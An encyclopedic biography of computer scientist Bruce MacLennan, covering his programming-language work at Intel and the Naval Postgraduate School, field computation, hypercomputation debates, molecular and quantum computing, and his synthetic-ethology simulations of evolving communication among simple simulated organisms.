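# Bruce MacLennan: career, research and writings on machine consciousness

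## Education, Intel and programming languages, 1972–1987

Bruce J. MacLennan is an American computer scientist who joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in 1987. He first worked on programming languages and later wrote about whether a robot could have subjective experience, the central question in the debate on machine consciousness. A language designer must decide what the symbols in a program stand for and how a machine's internal states relate to things outside it, and the debate depends partly on the same questions.

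MacLennan earned a BS in mathematics, with honors, from Florida State University in 1972, then an MS (1974) and a PhD (1975) in computer science from Purdue University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Bruce J. MacLennan*. IGI Global's *Bruce MacLennan* gives the same degrees and dates. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Bruce J. MacLennan* lists his doctoral thesis as *Semantic and Syntactic Specification and Extension of Languages*, with Victor B. Schneider as advisor. A programming language's syntax determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and its semantics determines what those programs mean. An extensible language lets programmers add their own types and notation.

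Before finishing his master's degree, MacLennan published *Fen* (1973), a four-page paper on semantics in *Communications of the ACM*, which he later cited as "our fen theory" in *Values and Objects in Programming Languages* (1981). It sets out a formal system meant to describe programs better than set theory does. In ordinary set theory, two sets with the same members are the same set. This is awkward for computing, where two arrays can have identical contents and still be separate arrays. MacLennan dropped the axiom behind this rule and added another that supplies infinitely many instances of every set.

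Because the repair allowed many instances of everything, there were now many 5s, and MacLennan later asked which of them 2+3 should return. He solved this problem by treating a number as a whole class of equivalent instances. This worked because the theory's underlying logic still followed the ordinary rule that classes with the same members are the same class.

### Intel and the iAPX-432

MacLennan joined Intel in 1975 as a senior software engineer and worked on the architectures of the 8086, the first x86 processor, and the iAPX-432, a much less conventional design. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the iAPX-432 as object-oriented, with "capability-based addressing and user-definable typing".

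On a conventional processor an address is only a number, so a program can calculate any address, correct or not, and overwrite whatever is stored there. A capability is a reference that a program cannot forge and that carries specific rights, such as permission to read or change an object. A program without a capability for an object cannot reach it. On the 432 the unit of protection was the object, a chunk of data with its own type, and the hardware checked the types of large objects.

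Such a machine needed a language that could use these facilities. At Intel, MacLennan and Bill Brown designed a prototype language as a learning tool, a first attempt at the design problems of concurrency, modularity and protection. Its specification is dated March 1978, and an implementation in Simula followed in 1978 and 1979. Intel later released the work from secrecy, and MacLennan published the part on abstract types in *Abstraction in the Intel iAPX-432 Prototype Systems Implementation Language* (1983).

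An abstract type specifies what one can do with a thing but not how it works inside. In one example, a message stack is anything with operations to push a message on, pop one off, and test whether the stack is empty. MacLennan wrote two versions, one storing its messages in a sequence of unlimited length and the other in an array of fixed size. A program can switch between them because it has access only to the public operations. In the prototype, the programmer controlled this information hiding by marking some attributes of a structure public and leaving the rest private.

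Objects with the same operations do not necessarily behave the same way, however. The language treated anything with the four operations reset, more, next and put as a "file", even a defective one that accepted data and never gave it back. The prototype addressed this with trademarks, an idea MacLennan took from the computer scientist J. H. Morris. Only the module that declares a trademark can attach it, so a copying procedure can be restricted to files from a trusted module ("Acme" files, in the report). A seal also hides an object's contents from every module except the one that made it. In MacLennan's example, a library of subatomic particles seals each particle's spin and charge, so outside programs can combine particles or request a charge but cannot handle the underlying numbers directly. The 432 supported both trademarks and seals in hardware.

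### Values and objects

In 1979 MacLennan left Intel for the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. He was an assistant professor until 1983 and an associate professor until 1987, and served as acting chair in 1984–85. His best-known idea from these years is the distinction between values and objects. The 432 language already had this distinction, and he explained it fully in his April 1981 report, which *SIGPLAN Notices*, a newsletter for programming-language researchers, printed in December 1982.

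Numbers are the clearest examples of values. For MacLennan, the number 2 is an abstraction that covers every pair that has existed or could exist, so it has no history. Nobody creates or destroys it, nothing can alter it, and it makes no sense to ask how many 2s there are. An object, by contrast, exists in time. It comes into being, may cease to exist, and remains the same object as it changes. Two typewriters with identical attributes are still separate objects.

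MacLennan gives the example of a bank account that holds $2. When the owner deposits another dollar, the account changes to hold $3, but the number 2 does not turn into 3. The account used to contain a pair of dollars and now contains a triple, and the number 2 still covers all pairs, including the one that no longer exists. Similarly, the programmer's instruction `x := x + 1` changes which number the name `x` denotes, but not the numbers themselves.

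A language can get this wrong in either direction. Suppose two people share the account and the language treats it as a value. Because copying a value is always harmless, the system may give each person a copy. If one of them then deposits a dollar, the other still sees $2, as if the deposit had never been made.

The opposite mistake is to treat a number as an object, and early FORTRAN could make it. Martin (2020), in *FORTRAN*, a set of course slides drawn from MacLennan's later textbook, gives a subroutine called SWITCH that sets its argument to 3. FORTRAN passes a subroutine the address of its argument so that the subroutine can write a result back. If a program calls SWITCH with the constant 2, the subroutine overwrites the place in memory where the compiler keeps that constant, and the program may then compute 2 + 2 as 6.

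The distinction matters most in practice when data is shared. If A and B are two names for one array containing (5, 3, 8), and one part of a program changes A's second element to 4, another part that reads B will get (5, 4, 8). This behavior is right for a joint account, but it would surprise a programmer who took B for a fixed list of numbers. Values avoid the problem because they cannot change, so the system can freely share or copy them.

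MacLennan complained that most languages take this decision away from the programmer. They treat simple data such as integers as values and compound data such as arrays as objects, regardless of what the problem calls for. Arrays can be treated as values too. In the language APL, a programmer who avoids assignment can do long calculations with arrays, and each operation produces a new array and leaves the old one intact. To prevent uncontrolled change, he suggested that every name keep one fixed meaning within its context, as "Aristotle" does in English, and that change happen only inside objects. He admitted that it was hard to tell, without designing such a language, whether anyone would find it convenient.

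In *A View of Object-Oriented Programming*, MacLennan (1983) argued against abolishing objects altogether, as functional languages do. These languages, which he usually called "applicative", build programs entirely from expressions that compute values, and they have no changeable memory. But programs often model parts of the world, and those parts often change. A purely functional program can handle this by packing the whole state into one large value and passing it from function to function, each of which returns an updated version. The functions then collect long lists of arguments, and the program loses the clarity that was the reason for using a functional language. He thought the problem was worst in operating systems, databases, graphics and simulation.

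He had argued in 1981 that a language with only objects also fails. Programmers would have to keep track of separate instances of what they think of as one number, and might accidentally update a shared instance or fail to notice that two instances are equal. So languages need values for abstractions and objects for things that exist in time.

The 1983 report also contains a design that combines them. A program's state is a set of relations among objects. Rules, which MacLennan compared to causal laws, change those relations. When a rule's condition holds, its action adds or deletes entries in relations. For example, a one-dollar deposit would delete the entry (account, 2) from the balance relation and add (account, 3), and an ordinary functional expression would compute the 3. Several rules may apply at once, so a state can have more than one possible successor. The formal semantics therefore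 defines a relation between earlier and later states instead of a single-valued function. The design also uses capabilities. A program can access a relation only through a capability, which pairs the relation's identifier with some combination of rights to read, add and delete.

The identifiers answer a philosophical worry. Leibniz held that things alike in every respect are one thing:

$$x = y \iff \forall P\,\bigl(P(x) \iff P(y)\bigr)$$

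A computer can record only finitely many properties, so two records may match on all of them and still represent different people. MacLennan used "intension" for what an object is meant to model and "extension" for the set of relations it currently belongs to. Two objects can have the same extension by coincidence, and a unique identifier distinguishes them. In his account, the intension comes from the people who built the model, because the recorded data don't determine it.

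In March 1996, in the online discussion group comp.lang.ada, Michel Gauthier credited MacLennan's 1982 paper with the first publication of the distinction between values and objects. O'Keefe (1996), in *"Object" types vs. "Value" types*, objected that Simula 67 already had separate signs, `:=` for assigning a value and `:-` for assigning a reference to an object, because its designers understood the two as distinct. Dewar (1996), in the same thread, thought the idea was even older and clearly present in LISP 1.5, where lists mostly behave as values.

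Both are right about priority, and MacLennan had not claimed otherwise. He used LISP as an example in 1981, wrote that the concepts were implicit in most languages, and in 1983 pointed readers to papers of 1976 and 1980 in which David Lomet of IBM drew a distinction "very similar to ours". He did claim a better foundation. Lomet's objects were regions of storage, while MacLennan's were models of things in the world, which he considered more fundamental. O'Keefe also asked how the distinction differed from the familiar one between mutable and immutable data. The 1981 report has a fair answer, which is that a value is unchangeable and also has no separate copies to tell apart. A language that lets a program ask whether two equal, unchangeable lists are "the same list" is still treating them as objects.

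### The textbooks

MacLennan's *Principles of Programming Languages: Design, Evaluation, and Implementation* went through three editions. Holt-Saunders published the first, MacLennan (1983), *Principles of Programming Languages*, though that date comes from a single online bibliography entry, which gives the third edition's ISBN. The dates of the other two are secure. Holt, Rinehart and Winston published the second, MacLennan (1987), at 568 pages, and Oxford University Press published the third, MacLennan (1999), at 509 pages.

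The book examines languages one at a time, each as a whole and in its historical setting, and draws general design principles from their strengths and flaws. The third edition prints the principles inside its front cover, and Cal Poly Humboldt's *MacLennan's Principles of Programming Languages* reproduces nineteen of them. Some are close to slogans ("The only reasonable numbers are zero, one, and infinity"), and they can conflict. For example, checking every operation at run time would serve the Security Principle, under which no program that violates the language's definition should escape detection. But it would also slow down programs that never needed the checks, which goes against Localized Cost, the rule that features should burden only the programs that use them.

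The second chapter applies this method to FORTRAN, which has two kinds of multi-way jump that look almost alike. In `GOTO (20, 30, 40, 50), N`, the variable N holds a position in the list, so a 3 sends the program to statement 40. In `GOTO N, (20, 30, 40, 50)`, N holds the memory address of the statement to jump to. In Martin's account, a programmer stores the address of statement 20, say 347, in N and then writes the first form by mistake. The machine looks for the 347th entry in a list of four without checking the range, and jumps to wherever the contents of that memory location point.

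This breaks the principle of Syntactic Consistency, which requires different things to look different. It also breaks Defense in Depth, which requires an error missed by one safeguard to be caught by another. The compiler cannot detect the mistake because FORTRAN stores both list positions and addresses in ordinary integer variables. A separate type for statement labels would let the compiler catch it before the program ran. SWITCH, the subroutine that rewrites the constant 2, violates the Security Principle.

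Teachers kept using the book for decades. Leavens taught from the second edition in 1989 and 1990, and Martin's slides date from 2020. The course page *Programming Language Design Principles* applies the zero-one-infinity rule to Scala, which is much newer than the book's first edition. Scala lets a class have any number of traits (reusable bundles of behaviour). A limit of three would be arbitrary and so bad design, and FORTRAN's limit of three array dimensions is open to the same criticism.

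MacLennan's second textbook, *Functional Programming: Practice and Theory* (MacLennan, 1990), deals with the value side of his distinction. Addison-Wesley published it at 596 pages. According to the publisher's synopsis, it teaches functional programming as a method for deriving programs and proving them correct, and it uses standard mathematical notation rather than any one language. By then MacLennan had been at Tennessee for three years, and his research had moved on to natural computation, meaning computation that occurs in nature or is modelled on natural processes. His report on field computation dates from 1987.

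## Tennessee and new models of computation, from 1987

Most AI programs of the 1980s stored knowledge as propositions, statements that a program can combine by logical rules. This suits knowledge that people can put into words, such as the rules of chess. In *Field computation and nonpropositional knowledge*, MacLennan (1987) argued that AI also needed the practical knowledge that physical skills depend on, which propositions represent badly. For example, people who can catch a ball usually can't explain how they do it. The Naval Postgraduate School issued the report in September 1987, the year he moved to Tennessee.

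MacLennan thought AI would need this embodied knowledge to interpret sensory input and coordinate movement. The biological evidence suggested to him that animals do both in a way very unlike digital computation, so he concluded that AI needed a new kind of machine, the field computer. He used the term for neurocomputers (machines modelled on networks of nerve cells), optical computers, molecular computers and any other massively parallel analog computer. An analog computer works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, instead of digits.

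MacLennan used "massively parallel" to mean having so many processors that one can treat their number as a continuous quantity. Engineers who design pipes similarly treat water as continuous, although it consists of molecules.

The argument now looks right about the style of computation, but not about the need for a new kind of computer. In *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, Bournez and Pouly (2018) point out that neural networks, which hold what they learn in numerical connection strengths, went on to succeed at recognising speech and images. These networks ran mostly on digital hardware. Bournez and Pouly add that TensorFlow, a popular software library for neural networks, can in many respects be regarded as a library for analog computations.

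### The post at Tennessee

MacLennan joined the computer science faculty at Knoxville as an associate professor. C2 Wiki's *Bruce Mac Lennan* lists his teaching and research subjects there as complex systems and emergent computation, including artificial life, the evolution of language, field computation and connectionism (the study of networks of simple, neuron-like units). In the mid-1990s he also began writing about consciousness and its hypothetical smallest constituents, which he called protophenomena.

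He also served as editor-in chief of the *International Journal of Nanotechnology and Molecular Computation*, which dates from 2009, according to IGI Global. According to TechEmergence (2015), he had given up the editorship by August 2015 but was still an associate professor, in what was by then the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. *Topographic Representation for Quantum Machine Learning* (MacLennan, 2019) gave the same department as his affiliation in May 2019. Neither source shows whether he still held the faculty post in 2026.

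### How a field computer works

A field is a quantity spread over a continuous domain. The function φ(x) gives the amount of that quantity at position x, such as the brightness at a point in an image. A digital photograph also counts as a field if it has enough pixels to be treated mathematically as continuous. A field computer takes in the whole image as one piece of data, unlike older analog machines. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised analog computer as a circuit with a finite number of units, in which each wire carries a single varying quantity.

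The simplest operations on fields are linear ones:

$$\psi(x) = \int K(x,y)\,\varphi(y)\,dy$$

The function K, called the kernel, determines how strongly the input at each point y contributes to the output at x. If K is large only when x and y are close, each output point is an average over its neighbourhood, which blurs the image. A different kernel gives the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves.

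Linear operations have a severe limitation. The response to two inputs together is always the sum of the responses to each, and much of perception does not work like that. To get nonlinear operations, MacLennan generalised Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a known point by adding up simpler terms. Suppose T is an operation on fields whose result for some field φ₀ is already known, and let h be the difference between φ₀ and the new input. Then

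$$T(\varphi_0+h)(x) \approx T(\varphi_0)(x) + \int K_1(x,y)\,h(y)\,dy + \frac{1}{2}\iint K_2(x,y,z)\,h(y)\,h(z)\,dy\,dz + \cdots$$

The first integral is the linear operation again. The second covers the joint effect of pairs of input points, the next term would do the same for triples, and so on. For example, if an operation squares the brightness at every point, then (φ₀ + h)² = φ₀² + 2φ₀h + h², so the series stops after the second-order term and gives the exact answer.

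This is the basis of the universal field computer, a field computer that can emulate any other. It only has to multiply and integrate, and the kernels serve as its program. The kernels can be very large, however. For a field sampled at 1,000 points, K₁ has a million entries and K₂ has a billion. The scheme also works best for smooth operations, because an abrupt one, such as a switch that flips at a threshold, has no Taylor series at the jump.

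The 1987 report applied the theory to image processing and to a continuous version of Bart Kosko's bidirectional associative memory, a network that recalls either half of a stored pair when given the other. The basic mechanism is short enough to work through. Let φ be the picture of a face and ψ the pattern that stands for its owner's name, and scale φ so that ∫φ(y)²dy = 1. Store the pair in the kernel K(x,y) = ψ(x)φ(y). Presenting the face then gives

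$$\int \psi(x)\,\varphi(y)\,\varphi(y)\,dy = \psi(x)\int \varphi(y)^2\,dy = \psi(x)$$

so the name comes back exactly. Integrating ψ against the same kernel over x instead of y returns the face, up to a constant factor.

To store several pairs, one adds their kernels. Recall stays perfect if the stored faces don't overlap, meaning that the integral of the product of any two is zero. If two faces have an overlap of 0.1, presenting the first returns its own name plus a tenth of the other's name. A purely linear memory cannot remove this interference.

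### Nonlinear results from linear machines

MacLennan drew on the brain for a different way to compute nonlinear functions. Many regions of cortex contain topographic maps, which represent a value by where activity occurs. For example, neurons that respond to different pitches are arranged in order of pitch. In *Field Computation in Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, MacLennan (1999) argued that field computation usefully describes many processes in the brain and can compute nonlinear functions of several inputs at once.

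Suppose a map has one location for each number, and connections run from location 3 to location 9 of a second map, from 4 to 16, and so on. Activity at 3 then produces activity at 9. The connections compute squares, a nonlinear function, although the operation on the activity is linear. If 3 and 4 are both active at different strengths, 9 and 16 become active at those respective strengths in a single step. The kernel is a sum of input–output pairs, as in the associative memory. The drawback is that every value needs its own location, although a brain can reduce the number needed by using many broadly tuned neurons together to represent each value.

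In a 1993 paper for the Santa Fe Institute, MacLennan and the physicist David Wolpert took the linear approach further. They proved that a field computer governed by a purely linear equation can be computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time.

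The result is surprising because a linear system can't even compute "A and B". If it gives no response to A alone and none to B alone, it must give none to both. MacLennan and Wolpert got round this by checking only whether each neuron's activation exceeded a threshold, set at zero, when they read the output. Consider a neuron with activation a + b − 1.5, where a and b are each 0 or 1 and a constant input supplies the −1.5. Its activation is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so it exceeds zero exactly when A and B are both true. Nobody can say in advance how many steps a general computation will take, so "output-flagging" neurons cross the threshold when the answer is ready.

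One such neuron is not enough to make a computer, and a linear machine can't use its thresholded output in the next step. The topographic map gives an idea of how a linear system could still work as a computer. If each possible state of an ordinary computer had its own place in the field, a linear operation could move activity from each state's place to that of its successor. The field would have to be impractically large, since a computer with just 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states. MacLennan and Wolpert compared their own method to physics, where Schrödinger's equation is linear but the large-scale world that arises from it is not.

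*Universal neural field computation* (2013) later used a nonlinear approach to show that neural fields can perform universal computation. It built on earlier work, including Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's proof that a network of about 900 units can implement a universal Turing machine, with the tape held essentially in the activations of two of them. Two numbers can hold an unlimited tape only if they have unlimited digits. Such proofs establish what an ideal machine could do, but nobody could build one exactly as described. Nobody could build a Turing machine exactly as described either, since every real computer has finite memory.

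### Turing machines as the wrong frame

MacLennan came to think that Turing's model was the wrong standard for natural computation. He gave an invited talk on the subject at a workshop in Sheffield in September 2006, and *Super-Turing or Non-Turing?* developed the argument. Every model, he wrote, has a "frame of relevance", meaning the assumptions it rests on and the questions it is useful for answering. The Turing machine came out of research into what can be derived in formal mathematics by mechanically following rules.

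For that question it doesn't matter how long a step takes. A proof may have any finite length, and the time each line takes doesn't affect its validity. *Integral Biomathics*, a paper on theoretical biology that draws heavily on MacLennan's work, reports that he calls this "sequential time", in which steps come in order but have no fixed duration. Theorists therefore usually compare algorithms by how quickly the number of steps grows with input size, N, and class polynomial growth as tractable and exponential growth as intractable.

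MacLennan pointed out how odd this looks outside mathematics. By the usual standard, an algorithm that takes N¹⁰⁰ years counts as fast, and one that takes 2ᴺ nanoseconds counts as impractically slow. For an input of size 40, the second finishes in about 18 minutes, while the first takes a number of years with 161 digits.

An animal faces inputs of limited size and has limited time to respond. MacLennan argued that in nature, a useful answer must arrive in time for the inputs that actually occur, despite noise, error and damage, and that the number of neurons needed to produce it also matters. He proposed models of computation built around real-time response, continuity, indeterminacy and parallelism.

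This is a good criticism of relying on growth rates alone. It is weaker as a criticism of digital computing, because engineers ask the same questions about ordinary machines. Designers of car brake software, for example, measure worst-case response times in milliseconds, because a proof that those times grow polynomially wouldn't be enough. So the argument shows that Turing's model leaves out things that matter to organisms, but it gives no reason to think that a digital computer can't simulate what organisms do.

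### The dispute over hypercomputation

Hypercomputation is the computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, by a general method, whether any given program will ever stop. Field computation can look like a candidate because a continuous quantity has infinitely many digits, which could in principle encode the answers. *Integral Biomathics* lists an idealised analog computer as a possible hypercomputer if physics allows computation with arbitrary real numbers, and cites MacLennan's work of 1990.

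The logician Martin Davis was the best-known critic of such proposals. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, he objects that somebody would have to put the uncomputable information into the machine before getting any out. He also argues that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. If a box printed a million correct answers to the halting problem, an ordinary program could print the same answers from a stored table. *Practical Intractability* (2012) likewise treats the physical feasibility of these machines as the main question.

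Defenders of the subject have answered that one can study such machines as pure mathematics. In a March 2004 exchange quoted in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (Davis, 2004), the philosopher Toby Ord separated the mathematical study of models stronger than Turing machines from the question of whether physics permits them. He thought the mathematical study was no less sound than the established theory of computable functions.

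MacLennan's main claim doesn't depend on which side is right. He called the possibility of computing more functions "important and interesting", but argued that there are many other ways to go beyond Turing's model. Stepney (2007), in *Non-Classical Hypercomputation*, similarly proposed widening hypercomputation to go beyond other assumptions of classical computing, as well as trying to solve the halting problem. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, disputed Peter Wegner and Eugene Eberbach's stronger claim that new models overcome fundamental limits of Turing machines.

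MacLennan's practical proposals also need little precision, so they can't rely on the infinitely many digits of a real number. In the quantum paper he treated 1% accuracy as adequate for many uses of machine learning, and he noted that a finite set of values can approximate a continuous field.

This protects him from Davis's criticism but weakens another part of his case. If finite precision is enough, a digital computer can imitate a field computer as closely as anyone needs. The case for new models then depends on whether they explain brains better or lead to faster or cheaper machines. According to *Integral Biomathics*, MacLennan argued in 2003 that computation in natural neural networks *requires* continuous, non-Turing models. His arguments about time and precision don't establish this requirement. In *Super-Turing or Non-Turing?* he wrote that new models should "supplement" Turing's,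 which is much easier to defend.

Fields have some independent support as a way to describe brains. *Universal neural field computation* describes how other researchers use layers of neural fields to model perception and cognition. MacLennan's general theory of field computers seems to have had less influence. Bournez and Pouly give computational fields one short paragraph in their long survey.

### Molecules, materials and microrobots

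In 1997 MacLennan spent the summer in Budapest as a fellow of the Institute for Advanced Studies at the Collegium Budapest, which had elected him for his experiments on the evolution of communication. There he also worked on models of the chemistry that preceded life, according to IGI Global, and this led to a project on molecular computing in the late 1990s. The chemical models used combinators, symbols from mathematical logic with very simple rules for rewriting expressions. Two are enough to express any computable function:

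$$K\,x\,y \rightarrow x \qquad\qquad S\,x\,y\,z \rightarrow x\,z\,(y\,z)$$

This K is unrelated to the kernels above. The expression S K K x, for example, becomes K x (K x) and then x, so S K K is a program that returns its input unchanged.

Combinators are a natural choice for chemistry because each rule applies only to a small piece of structure, much as a reaction involves only the molecules that meet. The order in which the rules apply can't change the final result, so nothing has to direct the process from outside. MacLennan wanted molecules to assemble and control tiny structures by carrying out such rewriting themselves. But chemical reactions can run backwards and heat causes errors, and in 2006 he argued that models of computation at this scale must allow for both from the start. IGI Global calls the project a "theoretical investigation", though it later won a grant from the US National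 Science Foundation.

The U-machine was also an abstract model, but a more general one, intended for the time when manufacturers can no longer make conventional electronics much smaller. MacLennan described it in *The U-Machine* as a way to do massively parallel computation in bulk materials. The machine would represent an input such as an image as a point in a Hilbert space, where a list of coefficients can describe a whole function, much as a fundamental and its overtones make up a musical note. It could then transform the image by operating on the coefficients. Its connections would form by a process modelled on how nerves grow in an embryo.

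By 2019 MacLennan was applying the idea of growth to robots. His chapter on artificial morphogenesis, named after the process by which an embryo takes shape, deals with how to coordinate very large numbers of microrobots so that they assemble complex objects with structure at several scales. He drew on continuum mechanics, the physics of fluids and deformable solids, which describes material by quantities such as density and flow and ignores the individual particles. This applies the 1987 definition of massive parallelism to robots instead of processors. He had no such swarm to program, so the chapter only proposes how one could be controlled.

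In the quantum paper, which he first circulated in 2018, MacLennan returned to topographic maps. Quantum processes are linear, but neural networks depend on nonlinear functions, so he represented each value by a location, which allowed a linear operation to compute a nonlinear function of many values at once. Quantum operations must also be reversible, and he proved that the method meets this condition directly when the function is continuous and pairs inputs with outputs one to one. Addition loses information, since 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5, so the machine needs extra "garbage" outputs to preserve it.

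He worked out two versions. In the first, the locations are the basic states of a whole register of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Seven qubits are enough to represent a number to within 1%, but with many functions the answer comes out weakened relative to the garbage. The second version avoids this by giving every location its own qubit, which takes about 100 qubits for the same number. With n locations, each addition or multiplication then needs about 2n² qubits, or roughly 20,000 in this case. Multiplying two lists of ten numbers pairwise and adding the results takes 19 such operations, or about 380,000 qubits. MacLennan's formula for the total gives two million, which doesn't seem to follow from his figure for each operation. No quantum computer of 2019 had close to either number of qubits. The paper consists of constructions and proofs, and it leaves open how a machine should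 turn a map with several active values back into a single binary number.

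## Evolving communication among simple machines, 1989–2006

The experiments that earned MacLennan his Budapest fellowship dealt with the old philosophical question of how a symbol can come to mean something. In *Synthetic Ethology*, a paper he finished in November 1990, MacLennan (1992) argued that names such as "Santa Fe" can be explained by the things they stand for, but words such as "of" and "the" cannot. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he looked for meaning in how words are used. If somebody asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, a few stray molecules of H₂O don't justify a "yes", because what counts as water depends on what the speaker and hearer want it for.

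MacLennan thought ordinary AI programs were the wrong place to study this. A program may use the word "water" correctly only because it follows rules its programmers wrote, so the word means something to them but not to the machine. Philosophers call this derived intentionality ("intentionality" is the property of being about something). Human speech has original intentionality, because it means something to the speakers themselves. MacLennan later called this intrinsic intentionality.

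MacLennan wanted to find out how communication arises by studying signals that mattered to the creatures using them. Laboratory experiments on animals often remove whatever makes a behaviour matter. For example, researchers concluded from laboratory tests that honeybees were colour-blind, but Karl von Frisch showed that they could see colour by testing them while they were feeding. Ethologists avoid this problem by studying animals in their natural surroundings, but they can't control most of the variables there, and nobody can restart evolution.

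MacLennan's solution was synthetic ethology, which means building an artificial world, letting very simple creatures evolve in it, and studying them there. The artificial world is their natural environment, and the experimenter controls all of it. MacLennan called the creatures simorgs, short for "simulated organisms" and also the name of a bird in Persian legend that could reason and speak.

He also needed a test for communication that didn't depend on a simorg's intentions, so he used the ethologist Gordon Burghardt's definition. By that definition, communication occurs when one organism produces a signal, another responds, and the response tends to benefit the signaller or its group. An experimenter can check this by blocking the signals and seeing whether the group does worse.

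### How the simorgs lived

Each of the 100 simorgs had a private environment in one of eight numbered situations, which the program set at random. No simorg could detect another's situation. The simorgs also shared an environment that held one of eight symbols at a time, and any simorg could detect or replace the symbol.

The numbers stood for nothing outside the program, but MacLennan and Burghardt later offered an analogy, which Noble and Cliff repeat in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication* (1996). In this analogy, the private environments are hunting grounds that different kinds of prey wander into, and the shared environment is air that can carry only one sound. Catching each kind of prey takes two hunters and the right technique.

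A simorg was a table of 64 rules, one for each combination of symbol and situation. Under each rule, the simorg either emitted a symbol or performed one of eight actions. Simorgs had no memory, so the same combination always produced the same response. An action succeeded if its number matched the situation of the simorg that had last emitted a symbol, and both simorgs then got a point.

Suppose simorg A is in situation 6 and, following its table, emits symbol 4. Simorg B, whose turn comes next, is in situation 2. B's rule for symbol 4 and situation 2 is "action 6", which matches A's situation, so A and B get a point each. If C also responds with action 6, A and C get a point each. Then D emits symbol 1, which erases A's symbol, so an action now has to match D's situation to succeed.

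Each simorg had ten turns before the program reset all the situations, and after five such rounds the program chose two simorgs to breed and one to die. A high score made breeding more likely and death less likely, but guaranteed neither. The offspring got one stretch of its table from one parent and the rest from the other, with a 1% chance that a random rule would replace one it inherited. A normal run lasted 5,000 births.

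The element of luck proved necessary. In earlier versions, only the two highest scorers bred, and communication never evolved. MacLennan thought this was because the first simorgs to communicate scored worse than those that guessed, so strict selection removed them before a community of signallers could form.

Guessing earns an average of 6.25 points. A simorg with a random table acts on about half of its 50 turns and is right one time in eight, which gives 3.125 successes, each worth two points in total to the two simorgs involved.

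MacLennan ran the same starting population under three conditions. When the program blocked communication by constantly overwriting the shared symbol with a random one, the average score stayed close to 6.25. When it left the symbols alone, the average rose to 11.5. In the third condition, the program also let simorgs learn by correcting the rule behind each wrong action, though offspring didn't inherit the correction. The average then reached 55. It had started at about 45, because a simorg that had been corrected once could repeat the right answer for up to nine more turns.

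### Working out what the symbols meant

To see whether symbols had acquired regular uses, MacLennan counted how often each symbol accompanied a successful action for each situation. The counts form a table with eight rows and eight columns, which he called a denotation matrix. Its entropy measures how widely the successes are spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of successes in cell $k$. The entropy is 6 bits if all 64 cells have equal shares, and 3 bits if each symbol goes with exactly one situation and the eight pairings are equally common. In the 1990 runs, the entropy was 5.87 bits with communication blocked, 3.92 with communication allowed, and 4.21 with both communication and learning allowed.

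The evolved code was far from perfect. Symbol 4 went with situation 6 in 86% of its successful uses and with situation 7 in the rest. Symbol 6 most often indicated situation 0, but simorgs in situation 0 had most of their successes with symbol 1. MacLennan considered the whole table of symbols and situations, including the less common uses, to be the meaning of the symbols in that population at that time.

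However, low entropy doesn't always indicate a good code. If every success involved the same symbol and the same situation, the entropy would be zero, and the symbol would carry no information. The problem arose in a run of 50,000 births without learning, where MacLennan's measure of disorder fell to a value equivalent to about 2.4 bits, below the figure for the perfect code.

Simorgs can also score well without communicating. MacLennan found that the average score rose slowly even with communication blocked, and he explained how. If simorgs emit symbols in only three of the eight situations, the last emitter must have been in one of those three, so others can guess among three possibilities instead of eight without reading the symbol. He calculated that a uniform population doing this would average 20.83 points, and four simulations gave 20, 29, 21 and 23. That is as high as his communicating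 population got in 50,000 births without learning. The evidence for communication is therefore that this population improved much faster than the blocked one, which started from the same tables.

### The 1993 study and signals made of two symbols

In *Synthetic Ethology and the Evolution of Cooperative Communication* (1993), MacLennan and Burghardt reported two series of experiments, with runs of at least 5,000 breeding cycles. The first series had the same three conditions as before. Average fitness (the average score) rose about 26 times faster with communication than without it, and nearly 100 times faster with both communication and learning.

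These ratios are large and unstable because they divide by the blocked population's improvement, which was close to zero. (The 1990 run had given ratios of over 50 and nearly 150.) The difference in final scores was less impressive, with the communicating population averaging 10.28 points and the blocked one about 6.6.

In the second series, a simorg needed a pair of symbols to communicate effectively. MacLennan and Burghardt described the result as a "syntactically simple language", but according to Noble and Cliff, they also concluded that "making the step to multiple-symbol syntax is evolutionarily hard".

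*Evolution of Two Symbol Signals by Simulated Organisms*, Crumpton's 1994 master's thesis at Tennessee, shows how hard it is for simulated organisms (simorgs) to evolve two-symbol signals. With eight situations and only four symbols, one symbol can't identify a situation but a pair can. In a denotation matrix from MacLennan's two-symbol work, the successes fell into groups that depended only on the second symbol, so the simorgs were ignoring the first. The matrix's entropy was 5.1 bits, compared with 7 for random communication and 3 for perfect communication.

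Crumpton tried to make the task easier by keeping both symbols in the shared environment at once and giving each simorg two chances to respond each turn. Over ten runs, the highest average score rose from 23.2 to 63.5. Part of that gain must come from having twice as many chances to score. The code improved less. A pair of different symbols became the most common signal for some situation 1.4 times per run on average, up from 0.3, and the entropy didn't change. Using larger populations, changing the learning rule and adding predators didn't produce a better code.

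### Werner and Dyer, and the question of priority

MacLennan has claimed the first demonstration of communication evolving in artificial agents. The 1990 paper does not make this claim and cites similar work by Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer from the same conference series. Werner and Dyer simulated immobile females that could see and blind males that could move. The females evolved calls that guided males to them, and the males evolved the right responses.

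Werner and Dyer's world is easier to picture than MacLennan's, since real animals also have to find mates, but Crumpton quotes Werner and Dyer themselves as saying that MacLennan's is easier to analyse. An earlier simulation, by James Hurford in 1989, compared strategies for learning a code from others. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, in their 2003 review *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, describe it as perhaps the earliest in which agents encode and decode signals. MacLennan was certainly among the first to simulate communication, but whether he was the first depends on which simulations one counts.

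### Noble and Cliff's replication

Jason Noble and Dave Cliff, of the University of Sussex, each wrote a version of the program from the published descriptions to check one against the other. They did 20 runs per condition and compared the averages with the single run that MacLennan and Burghardt had presented as typical.

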